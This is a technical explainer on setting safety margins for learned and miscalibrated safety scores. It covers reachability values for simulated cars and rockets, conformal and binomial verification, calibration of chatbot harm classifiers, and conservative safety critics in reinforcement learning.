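# Setting safety margins on learned and miscalibrated safety scores

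## What a safety threshold does when the score behind it is wrong

A safety threshold is a cutoff on a score that software computes for an action, a physical situation or a piece of text. If the score falls on one side of the cutoff, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software blocks it, switches to a more cautious controller or sends the case to a person. Experimental self-driving cars use such thresholds, as do the filters that screen chatbot users' messages and the chatbots' replies.

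Engineers can compute the score exactly for small, well-understood machines, but for most other systems a neural network has to learn it from data, and a learned score is always partly wrong. A threshold that would be right for a perfect score then either lets unsafe cases through (leakage) or stops safe ones and loses useful work (over-conservatism). Engineers usually compensate with a safety margin, moving the threshold away from where it would belong if the score had no error. How far they should move it depends on how wrong the score is, in which direction, and on which cases.

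Three kinds of score matter here, and they do not all point the same way.

- A reachability value measures how much room a system can keep between itself and failure from now on, so higher is safer. A car heading for a wall has a value of 2 if hard braking would stop it two metres short.
- A failure probability, estimated by a safety critic (a model trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error), is higher when things are worse. A robot about to swing a full cup across a table might get 0.3, meaning that three in ten such moves end in a spill.
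- A harm score, from a harm classifier, is also higher when things are worse. A message asking for a stranger's home address might get 0.8.

Reachability values and failure probabilities are safety value functions because they account for what can happen later. A harm score usually rates only the text given to the classifier.

### Reachability values

The function h(x) measures how far a system is from failure, where x is the system's state, meaning everything relevant about it at one moment. Its value is positive until the system fails and zero or negative once it has failed. On its own, h is a poor guide to safety because it does not account for speed. A car ten metres from a wall has h = 10 whether it is parked or moving at 100 km/h.

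The reachability value V(x) fixes this by accounting for the whole future path. Each way of driving the car from x has a lowest value of h along its path, and V(x) is the highest of these lowest values. If the car needs eight metres to stop, V is 2. If it needs twelve, V is −2 and the crash is already unavoidable. The states with V at or above zero form the largest set from which some controller can keep the car safe forever. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this set for a simulated car on a race track, where it pulls in from the edges of the track as the car goes faster.

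Nobody has to search every possible path to find V. Let f(x,u) be the state that follows x when the controller applies the control u. Then V satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can come next:

V(x) = min{h(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}

The worst moment is either now or later, so the value of a state is the smaller of h(x) and the value of the best next state the controller can reach. A car with h = 10 whose best next state has value 2 gets 2, while a car with h = 1 and the same best next state gets 1.

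The equation also yields a controller. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, describe the standard arrangement. A nominal policy pursues the task and may be unsafe. At every step, a filter checks V at the state the nominal action would lead to. If V is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy picks the control with the highest V. If V is exact, zero is the right threshold and no margin is needed.

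An exact V is rarely on offer. The classical method solves for V on a grid, and its cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit at about five, and three simple cars avoiding one another already need nine. Hence the neural networks. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, connected the problem to reinforcement learning, but the equation above needed a change first. Applying it over and over does not steadily shrink the error in a guess at V (in mathematical terms it is not a contraction), as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The fix is a discount factor γ a little below 1:

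V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{h(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}

Discounting mixes the present distance into the value. The present distance is never smaller than the worst distance still to come, so the discounted value is always at or above the true one. Suppose γ = 0.8, a car has a present distance of h = 10, and its best next state has value −2. The formula gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.4, a positive score for a car that is going to crash. With γ = 0.99 the same car gets −1.88, which is much closer to the true value of −2. Some error on the unsafe side is therefore built into the training target, in addition to any error the network makes.

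### Failure probabilities and harm scores

*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) develops a strict yes-or-no safety critic, in which a state and action are unsafe if the state is unsafe now or the action leads to an unsafe state later. When outcomes are random, the critic instead estimates the probability of eventual failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) shows that this probability, which is one minus the probability of staying safe, also obeys a Bellman equation.

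A probability, unlike a distance, has no natural cutoff. A threshold of zero would block nearly everything, so somebody has to choose a tolerable risk.

Harm classifiers leave the same choice open. Many of those that screen chatbots are language models, known as guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the guard reads a prompt or an answer and predicts a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as the harm score, but this may not be the actual probability that the text is harmful.

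### Good order, bad numbers

A score can rank cases well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. It ranks well if unsafe cases get higher scores than safe ones. It is well calibrated if its values match the observed rates of harm, so that about 20% of the cases scored 0.2 turn out to be harmful. Halving every probability from a perfect classifier preserves the ranking but makes the scores miscalibrated. A score that is the same for every case, and equal to the overall share of harmful cases, is calibrated on average but can't distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones.

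A guard model can rank messages better than another model and still make worse decisions at a fixed threshold. Lek and colleagues compared their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with a dozen others on benchmarks that none of the training had targeted. The largest Qwen3Guard model ranked best, averaging 94.06 out of 100 on a measure that summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, against 92.66 for LLaDA-Guard. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was higher, at 0.1384 against 0.0875. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, Qwen3Guard also ranked better (89.79 against 84.52), but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 its F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms, was only 68.87 against LLaDA-Guard's 77.55.

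Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran a related test on six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, using seven benchmarks in which about half the items were harmful. All six models were overconfident. Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one number fitted on held-out examples. This cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change the ranking of items by confidence or any of the decisions. The decisions stayed the same because the threshold was 0.5, and dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a case across 0.5.

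A model can also have a low calibration error and still moderate badly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error of the five models that Hu ranked (0.127), but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its error was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem, flagging 85% of benign items and missing 8% of harmful ones.

### Which way the error points

The two moderators make opposite mistakes. An optimistic error makes something look safer than it is, while a conservative error makes it look more dangerous, and this distinction applies to all three kinds of score. An optimistic error makes a learned reachability value too high, but it makes a failure probability or harm score too low. In their work on learned values, Lin and Bansal treat optimistic errors as more safety-critical because these errors let states pass as safe and then fail.

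The size of an error in the learned score matters less than whether the error moves the score across the threshold. With a threshold of zero, learning a value of 5 metres where the true value is 3 has no effect, but learning 0.1 where the true value is −0.1 means that a state that leads to a crash is treated as safe. An average error over all states mixes these two kinds of error, so it is a poor basis for choosing a margin.

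An overly conservative threshold also causes problems. A car that brakes for every shadow is useless, and a moderator that flags 85% of harmless messages soon wears out the people who review them. The right balance between missed hazards and false alarms depends on how much harm each causes.

### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a request the probability p of being harmful. Let c_block be the cost of blocking a harmless request and c_leak the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is a mistake only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_block. Allowing is a mistake only if the request was harmful, so its expected cost is p × c_leak. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × c_leak is larger than (1 − p) × c_block, and rearranging gives the rule:

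block when p > c_block / (c_block + c_leak)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the threshold rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If wrongly blocking a request has a loss of 1 and letting a harmful one through has a loss of 99, the threshold is 0.01. At that risk, both choices have an expected loss of 0.99. Above it, blocking has the lower expected loss.

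The rule assumes that p is the true probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) states that the probabilities must be calibrated and that a score that only ranks cases is not enough. Suppose the classifier ranks perfectly but reports one third of the true risk. A request with a true risk of 3% then scores 1%, so a threshold of 0.01 passes requests with a true risk of up to 3%, three times the limit the system's designers chose. For a request just under 3%, the expected loss is about 2.97 if the system allows it and 0.97 if the system blocks it.

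In this case, simply lowering the threshold to 0.0033 makes the classifier again block everything above a true risk of 1%. This reduction, about 0.0067 on the classifier's own scale, is the safety margin. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that calibration only has to hold at the threshold, since for every other case it is enough to know which side of the threshold it falls on.

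But lowering the threshold works only if the error is the same everywhere. If the classifier reports a third of the true risk for requests in English and the full risk for requests in French, no single threshold is right for both. A threshold of 0.0033 is right for English but needlessly strict for French, where it blocks requests with a true risk of a third of a percent. Going back to 0.01 corrects this for French but lets through English requests with a true risk of up to 3%.

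An error of a factor of three is not extreme. The temperatures that Hu fitted ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. At those temperatures, a raw score of 0.01 is corrected to about 0.15 for OLMo and about 0.38 for Llama. Rescaling changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but it would change many at 0.01.

Those corrected figures are for a benchmark where half the items are harmful. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, and the requests otherwise resembled the benchmark's, Llama's 0.38 would fall to about 0.006. Calibration depends on both the score and the population of cases it is applied to. A difference between the cases used for training or calibration and those met in use is called a distribution shift, and it can make the scores miscalibrated even when the classifier has not changed.

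The mix of cases also affects which classifier to choose. Hu calculates a moderator's expected loss as (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the share of harmful content and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. With λ = 1 and π at 5% or less, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest loss even though it misses more than half of the harmful content, because it raises few false alarms. With λ = 99 and π = 1%, its loss is 0.63 per request, compared with 0.27 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

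### Setting a margin from past errors

A reachability value is a distance, so the cost rule does not apply to it directly, and in any case few learned scores come with a known, constant error. Split conformal prediction starts from the errors themselves. It sets the margin by ranking the errors that the score made on a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled cases kept out of training. The standard source is Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. For a learned reachability value, Tabbara and colleagues use it like this:

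1. Collect n states that played no part in training. From each one, run the backup policy in simulation and record the value it really achieves.
2. For each state compute the one-sided error, max(0, learned value − achieved value). An optimistic error counts at its full size and a conservative one counts as zero.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position ceil((n+1)(1−α)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. That error is q.
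4. In use, subtract q from every learned value. The nominal policy continues only if the result is above zero.

Subtracting q from the score is the same as raising the threshold from 0 to q, so q is the safety margin.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95. If q is 0.4 metres, a learned clearance of 1 metre becomes 0.6 metres and the nominal policy continues. A learned clearance of 0.3 metres becomes −0.1 metres and the backup policy takes over. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, where coverage is the probability that a new state's achieved value is at least its learned value minus q.

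To prove this, we rank the new state's error with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new state from the others, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore no larger than q. Ties can only raise this chance. The "+1" in the formula counts the new state.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the errors or the quality of the network. The guarantee therefore holds even for a terrible network, as Angelopoulos and Bates stress, but it may then be useless in practice. If the errors reach ten metres, q does too, and the car will be under the backup policy almost all the time.

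A small calibration set also limits how small α can be. With 99 errors, the smallest usable α is 1%, which sets q to the largest error. A smaller α would require a 100th error, so q becomes infinite and the filter stops everything. A miss rate of one in ten thousand requires at least 9,999 calibration cases.

For harm scores the method has to be adapted, because nobody can observe the true risk of a single message, only whether it was harmful. One option is to calibrate on harmful cases alone, which Angelopoulos and Bates cover under class-conditional prediction. If a filter blocks every message that scores at or above the fifth-lowest harm score among 99 messages known to be harmful, it will block a new harmful message with a probability of at least 95%. This doesn't limit how many harmless messages the filter also blocks. Conformal risk control, an extension of the method, picks a threshold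 that keeps an average loss below a chosen level.

### What "95%" is an average over

The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases is formally called exchangeability. It holds if reordering all the cases in any way would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition, but cases from a changing source generally do not.

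A safety filter can break the assumption that calibration errors represent later ones, because the filter changes which cases occur. Tabbara and colleagues collected their calibration states while the filter switched at a threshold of zero. Once the margin is in place, the filter switches earlier and the car ends up in different states, so the earlier errors may no longer be representative. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second round of calibration on whole trajectories driven with the margin switched on. Harm classifiers can have the same problem, because some people change what they write when the filter blocks them.

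Even if exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all cases and doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for any particular kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one still meets a 90% coverage guarantee. For a car, the smaller group could be wet roads.

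Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) report in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for every individual case are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. A partial answer is to calibrate each known group separately, with its own q. This requires 99 measured errors on wet roads as well as 99 on dry ones, and it doesn't help with groups that nobody thought to label.

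The figure is also an average over calibration sets, whereas a team calibrates once and uses the q it gets. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, the team's actual coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Roughly one team in twenty would get less than 91% even if it did everything right. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

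α describes how often errors exceed the margin across all new states, and it is easily mistaken for the failure rate among the actions the filter allows. With α = 0.05, around 50 of 1,000 new states have errors larger than the margin. If a strict filter lets the nominal policy continue in only 100 of the 1,000, all 50 could be among those 100, and the guarantee would still hold. An overrated state is not necessarily unsafe, but it is more likely to clear the threshold because the error raises its score. This problem grows when a system searches many options for the best-scoring one. The failure rate among allowed actions has to be measured on those actions.

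## Three simulated cars and a rocket: shifting the boundary of a learned safe set

Lin and Bansal measure the failure rate among allowed states directly. They pick a threshold on a learned reachability value, draw many starting states that pass it, run the learned controller from each in simulation and count the failures. In their main example, one controller steers three cars that drive at a constant 0.6 metres per second, and two cars collide if they come within 0.25 metres of each other. In two further examples, a rocket has to reach a landing zone.

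### Learning the value from its own equation

The three-car problem has nine state variables because each car has two position coordinates and a heading. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, solved a three-variable problem on a grid with 101 points per variable, or about a million points. A nine-variable grid with as many points per variable would have about 10^18 points, and storing a four-byte number for each would take more than four million terabytes. Earlier attempts at seven variables used a very coarse grid and quickly accumulated numerical errors.

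The usual shortcut of solving the problem for each pair of cars and combining the answers overestimates the safe set, because a car that swerves away from one neighbour may hit the other. In Bansal and Tomlin's version, where one vehicle chases two others, the pursuer can force them to collide from positions that the pairwise calculation marks as safe.

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state x and a time t and returns a learned value V̂(x,t). The value now covers a fixed period ending at time T. Nobody has correct values to train the network on, so the training uses the equation that the true value must satisfy. This is a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation:

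min{∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x,u), h(x) − V} = 0, with V(x,T) = h(x)

f(x,u) is the rate at which the state changes under the control u, and ∇V is the slope of the value V in each state variable. The first term inside the braces is the rate at which the value changes along the best path. It is zero when the worst moment is still to come, because the value stays constant along that path until then. The second term is zero when the worst moment is now, because V then equals h. Time T is the end of the period, so the value there is the present distance from failure.

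During training, a program draws random states and times, computes how far the left side is from zero, and adjusts the network to reduce that distance. The condition at time T is needed because a constant can also satisfy the rest of the equation. Training starts at T and works backwards, so the network learns the later values before the earlier ones that depend on them.

The equation contains slopes, which is a problem for ReLU networks, the most common type. They are made of flat pieces, and their slopes jump from one piece to the next, so Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions inside the network instead. On a two-vehicle problem with a known solution, their network put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Networks with other functions had a mean squared error about ten times as large. Training for three vehicles took 20 hours. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that some prediction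 error is inevitable and that this makes a theoretical safety guarantee difficult.

### The highest-scoring failure

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, proposed a correction for this error. Let V̂(x) be the learned value at the start of the period, and let J(x) be the achieved value, meaning the lowest h along the path when the learned controller drives from x. The correction is

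δ = max{V̂(x) : J(x) ≤ 0}

δ is the highest learned value of any state from which the learned controller fails. The corrected safe set contains only the states with V̂(x) above δ.

This set is safe because δ is the highest learned value among the states from which the controller fails. The controller therefore succeeds from every state with a learned value above δ. The true value of a state is the value the best possible controller would achieve from it, so it is at least as high as the value this controller achieves.

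Suppose four states have learned values of 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 and achieved values of 0.3, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.2. Only the third state fails, so δ is its learned value, 0.4, and the first two states remain in the safe set. A margin wide enough to cover the largest optimistic error, 0.9 in the first state, would also reject the second state, which is safe. The only safe state that δ rejects is the fourth, whose value the network underestimated.

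δ can also be negative. For a single car avoiding a round obstacle, a well-trained network had a δ of −0.0016, so the correction slightly enlarged the safe set. Lin and Bansal then sabotaged the training by stopping after 8,000 passes instead of 100,000, and δ rose to 0.3728.

Finding δ exactly would mean checking every state, so the 2022 method estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw N random states from those above the current δ. In the first round, draw from all states.
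2. Run the learned controller from each.
3. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failures and go back to step 1 with fresh states.
4. If none fails, stop.

In the experiments, each round sampled 75,683 states, and the method typically stopped after three or four rounds. It guaranteed, with near certainty, that at most one in 1,000 states in the final set was unsafe. For the three cars, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set, and a check on a million new states found a failure rate of five in a million. The set was far safer than required because the method can't stop while any sampled state fails, and one failing state with a high learned value raises the threshold for all the others.

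### Counting failures instead of eliminating them

The later method of Lin and Bansal accepts some failures and adjusts the guarantee. An engineer chooses a level, which fixes a set S of states above it, and then draws N states independently from S. Each simulated run from one of these states is a rollout, and k is the number of rollouts that fail. If ε and β satisfy

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N,i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

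then, with confidence of at least 1 − β, no more than a share ε of S is unsafe. C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N rollouts if a share ε of S fails. If this probability is tiny but the engineer sees only k failures, the true share is almost certainly lower than ε. β is the chance that a lucky sample makes this conclusion wrong.

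With no failures, the sum has one term and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. Solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.0001 and β = 10^−16, this is 36.84 / 0.000100005, or about 368,000 rollouts. Relaxing β to 10^−4 would still require about 92,000, so extreme confidence takes only about four times as many rollouts. Reducing ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. The required number does not depend on the number of state variables.

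One set in the three-car problem had 731 failures in 3,684,118 rollouts, an observed rate of 0.0198%. ε is 0.021% with β = 0.1 and about 0.027% with β = 10^−16.

Accepting a few failures made the verified set much larger. With no failures, the set covered 0.56 of the state space at an assured safety level of 99.999%. Lin and Bansal raised the volume to 0.81 by accepting a few, which lowered the assured level to 99.974%. The permitted number of unsafe states therefore rose from 10 to 260 per million. Whether the larger set is worth the added risk depends on how bad a crash would be and how much the cars lose by staying out of the extra states.

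This method also benefits from more rollouts. If the observed failure rate stays the same, more rollouts bring ε closer to it, so a larger set can meet the same target. Under the older rule, they only reveal more failures to exclude.

### Why conformal prediction gives the same answer

The binomial condition comes from scenario optimisation, a method in control engineering that finds the best solution satisfying a random sample of constraints, sometimes after discarding a few of them. Lin and Bansal also derived it from split conformal prediction and proved that the agreement between the two methods holds in general.

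Each sampled state x gets the score −J(x), so failures have scores of zero or more. Scenario optimisation discards the k largest scores and finds the smallest number that is at least as large as all the rest. That number is the largest remaining score, which is the (N−k)th smallest of all N. Conformal prediction with a miss rate of α = (k+1)/(N+1) also takes the (N−k)th smallest score.

The guarantees match too. Each score can be replaced with its percentile in the whole population, written as a number between 0 and 1. If there are no ties, these percentiles are uniformly distributed, and the share of new states that the threshold covers is the (N−k)th smallest of N such random numbers. This share has a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution, and the Beta(95, 5) distribution for 99 calibration cases has k = 4. Coverage falls below 1 − ε only if at most k of the N numbers lie above 1 − ε, and the binomial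 sum is the probability of that.

Conformal prediction normally fixes k in advance and lets the threshold depend on the sample, whereas Lin and Bansal fix the set and then count k. The unsafe share of a fixed set is a single unknown number, so the Beta curve is not its distribution. The binomial bound still holds because it is derived for a fixed set. The average coverage of (N−k)/(N+1), which Lin and Bansal also quote, is not guaranteed in the same way.

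### Choosing the level after seeing the results

The bound applies to a set chosen before the rollouts. An engineer who compares 1,000 levels on the same rollouts and keeps the largest set that passes has 1,000 chances to accept a set that passed by luck. The simplest correction is to divide β by the number of levels. With β = 10^−16, ε = 0.0001 and no failures, correcting for 1,000 levels raises the number of rollouts from about 368,000 to about 437,000. The correction hardly matters at this β, because the chance of error across all 1,000 levels is at most 10^−13 even without it. With β = 0.05, the uncorrected guarantee would be worthless because the same sum is 50, and a bound above 1 rules nothing out.

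Another option is to choose the set first and test it on fresh rollouts. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization* (2025) recommends this holdout method and reports that, on several numerical examples, it gave much sharper bounds from fewer samples than existing data-driven reachability methods. The 2022 algorithm already draws fresh states in each round, so β is multiplied only by the number of rounds.

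*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn Then Test, a procedure that tests a list of candidate settings while keeping the chance that a bad one passes to at most β. It needs independent calibration trajectories from a single source. If the target ε is fixed and the settings are tested from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first failure, β doesn't have to be divided among the tests. A bad setting can be chosen only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most β.

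### When no shift is enough

A uniform shift moves the cutoff without changing how the network ranks states. If the network ranks unsafe states above safe ones, no choice of δ can separate them. In the hardest rocket problem, where the rocket must also avoid two no-go zones, no level of the learned value reached the target of 99.99% safety, and the verified volume was zero.

Lin and Bansal therefore sampled states, ran the learned controller from each and retrained the network to predict the value J(x) achieved in each rollout. They did not change the controller. An optimistic error counted 1,000 times as much as a conservative one of the same size. From the versions saved during training, they kept the one with the lowest δ on a separate validation set. They then applied the binomial test with ε = 0.0001 and β = 10^−16.

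| Problem | State variables | Verified volume before | Verified volume after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.8 |
| Rocket | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The gain for the cars is small, and most of the visible change is in situations where the third car is between the other two. For the rocket, many of the recovered states lead to paths that briefly leave the region used in training. The learned values outside that region were too pessimistic, but the controller still steered well. Retraining recovered these states because it used the controller's actual results. It can't recover states where this controller fails, even if a better one would succeed.

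### What the percentage covers

The 99.99% is again an average, this time over starting states drawn at random from the set. Lin and Bansal's volumes weight all parts of the state space equally, but some states occur more often in traffic than others. If some states come up 100 times as often on the road as in the sample, the failure rate could be as high as 1%.

States near the boundary are a particular concern because a filter that intervenes as late as possible switches to the safety controller there. Suppose the set consists of a million equal cells, and 100 of the 10,000 closest to the boundary are unsafe, while all the others are safe. The set as a whole passes at 99.99%, but 1% of the cells where the safety controller takes over are unsafe.

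The rollouts also use the same equations of motion as training. They include no wind, worn tyres or sensor errors, and since one controller steers all three cars, no car behaves unexpectedly. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Simulating an opponent would not fully solve this, because a more capable opponent might cause failures that the simulated one did not. Success for the rocket is defined by position alone, so a rocket that reaches the landing zone at full speed counts as having landed.

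### One shift for every region

In the sabotaged single-car example, the safety violations clustered at headings near 180 degrees, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. Lin and Bansal trained a second network on a million rollouts to predict where the errors were worst, split the states into ten groups by the network's output, and found a separate δ for each group. This increased the verified volume by 35%. The result depends heavily on the choice of groups, and they used a single δ for the rest of that work.

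Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, argue that the shape of the learned boundary can also be wrong. They simulated a drone race with 12 state variables, in which one drone must overtake another on the way to a gate. When the drone flies forward, as it often did in training, the levels of the learned value have regular shapes, and moving from one level to another is a reasonable correction. When the drone is descending, which training covered less well, the shapes are irregular and Lin and Bansal's methods have difficulty finding a level that fits.

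Their method redraws the boundary instead. It starts from the learned value and, after each new rollout, updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between measured points. It chooses states close to the current boundary, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Because these choices depend on earlier results, the states are not an independent sample and the binomial test doesn't apply to them.

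The guarantee comes from adapting Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm by Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes the original version, which finds the data point the model predicts worst, adds it to the training set, retrains, and repeats until the model makes no errors on the remaining points. If a model trained on 30 of 1,000 points gets the other 970 right, those 970 serve as a kind of test set. The guarantee is stronger when the algorithm picks fewer points.

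Finding the worst prediction requires the correct answer for every state, and here getting each answer requires running a rollout. Approximate Pick-to-Learn instead estimates each state's error from its distance to the boundary. It corrects these estimates by conformal prediction on a separate calibration set and stops once the corrected estimate is low enough for every remaining state.

Each run in the comparison used at most 222 rollouts: 40 to start the model, 93 to 112 for calibration and up to 70 that the algorithm picked. Deglurkar and colleagues counted a run as failed if it needed more than 70 picks, and they left failed runs out of the comparison. Only one variant of Lin and Bansal's tests needed fewer rollouts, and it wrongly excluded more safe states. These counts are for slices of the problem in which two to four of the 12 variables could change.

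The experiments also compared the false-inclusion rate (unsafe states marked safe) with the false-exclusion rate (safe states marked unsafe). Some level-shifting variants did well on one rate but worse on the other, while the active method balanced the two better. All the methods did worse in the descending case. Choosing states near the boundary tended to give lower error rates than choosing them at random, although both strategies used a similar number of samples and produced almost the same bound.

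The bound is weak. The theorem limits the share of states on the wrong side of the boundary to the sum of a Pick-to-Learn term, the conformal miss rate and a tolerance. Deglurkar and colleagues compare only the Pick-to-Learn term, which is between 0.012 and 0.022, with the 0.05 of Lin and Bansal's 2022 method. The full sum is 0.099 to 0.212. With only about 100 calibration states, the calibration set also has a roughly 5 to 10% chance of being unrepresentative enough to break the conformal part of the bound. Deglurkar and colleagues' figures for Lin and Bansal's later method need a correction too, because the lowest ε comes from trying 80 combinations of level and sample size.

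By comparison, 180 rollouts without a failure are enough to certify ε = 0.05 with β = 0.0001. The binomial test covers only unsafe states inside the set, while the active method's theorem covers errors in both directions, so the two numbers are not quite comparable. A team could also combine the approaches by redrawing the boundary with the active method and then running the binomial test on fresh rollouts from inside it.

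### Reducing the error before setting the margin

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, improve the learned value during training so that it needs less correction afterwards. They found that DeepReach's training can fail badly even when the network appears to satisfy its equation well. For a simple drone that only moves up and down, it produced a far too optimistic safe set, and the verified volume was zero.

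The remedy uses model predictive control, which simulates many possible control sequences and picks the best. From each sampled state, the program tries 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the one with the largest minimum clearance from failure, and repeats this ten times. Because a control sequence achieved that clearance in simulation, the true value should be at least as high, apart from small time-step errors. The network learns from both these examples and the equation. As training extends to longer periods, the learned value stands in for the later part of each plan. In a final stage, the penalty for marking an unsafe state as safe is 100 times the penalty for other errors.

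Feng and colleagues then applied Lin and Bansal's conformal verification with ε = 0.001 and β = 10^−16. The table gives the verified volumes as shares of the state space, except in the last row, which uses shares of the true set. The 40-variable system is an artificial test problem in which one variable influences the other 39.

| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | With model predictive control |
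|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a control-gain setting | 0% | 24.62% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.26% | 93.69% |
| Small race car | 7 | 0% | 76.08% |
| 40-variable system | 40 | 38.21% | 97.14% |

The verified sets are only slightly over-conservative where this can be checked. The vertical drone's true safe set is 26.22% of the state space, and the verified set misses 1.6 percentage points of that. For the quadrotor, 3.09% of states are already collisions, so the true safe set is at most 96.91% of the state space and the verified set misses at most 3.2 points.

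A network trained only on examples from model predictive control, without the equation, had a verified volume of zero for the vertical drone and the race car, even with about 10 million examples for the drone. Not working backwards in time also reduced the verified volume to zero for the quadrotor and the race car.

The method does not yet account for disturbances or errors in the equations of motion, and the verified periods are short, between 1 and 1.2 seconds. Feng and colleagues also tested the race car's learned value as a filter in 30 simulated runs of 25 seconds. Without the filter, the car crashed every time, after 36 metres on average, while with it the car never crashed and covered 187 metres on average. By the same binomial condition, the true crash rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence, after 30 runs without a crash.

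## Conservative safety critics: building the margin into training

Lin and Bansal correct a value function after training it, which they can do because failures in their simulator do no harm. A robot that learns by trial and error while it works has to rely on its safety critic before the critic is accurate. One remedy is to train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, which builds the safety margin into the score.

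### Thresholds set by hand

Two methods from 2020 show how a critic works without such a margin. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic where failures were tolerable and then used it on a harder task. The critic Q(s,a) estimates the probability that the robot eventually fails if it takes action a in state s. Its Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ × average of Q(s′,a′)

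c(s) is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. The robot rejects any action that scores above a threshold ε. If every action it samples is above ε, it takes the one with the lowest score.

The choice of ε changes what the agent does. In one simulated world, a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and random noise disturbs every step. With ε = 0.05 the agent walked around the pits, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed the bridge. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned ε during the first phase of training because trying out thresholds on the real task would be unsafe. Their safety proof assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its training covered every state and action the agent meets later, so it doesn't show how much error to allow for.

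A safety critic can also be more pessimistic than intended. If it is trained on everything the robot has done, including its random early behaviour, it rates careful steps as dangerous because reckless ones followed them in the data. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided this by training the critic on recent runs in which it was already filtering the actions. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with this method, and about three times as often without a critic.

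In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used a backup policy, trained to lower the critic's score, instead of resampling. They trained two critics and used the higher estimate, which is itself a small margin. They tuned the threshold separately for each task, to values from 0.05 to 0.35.

Because of discounting, these scores cannot be read directly as probabilities of failure. A failure certain to happen in n steps scores γ^n. In the maze task, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, a certain crash three steps away scores 0.125, so the nominal policy stays in control. At two steps the score is 0.25 and the backup policy takes over. As with reachability values, discounting makes the scores understate the risk.

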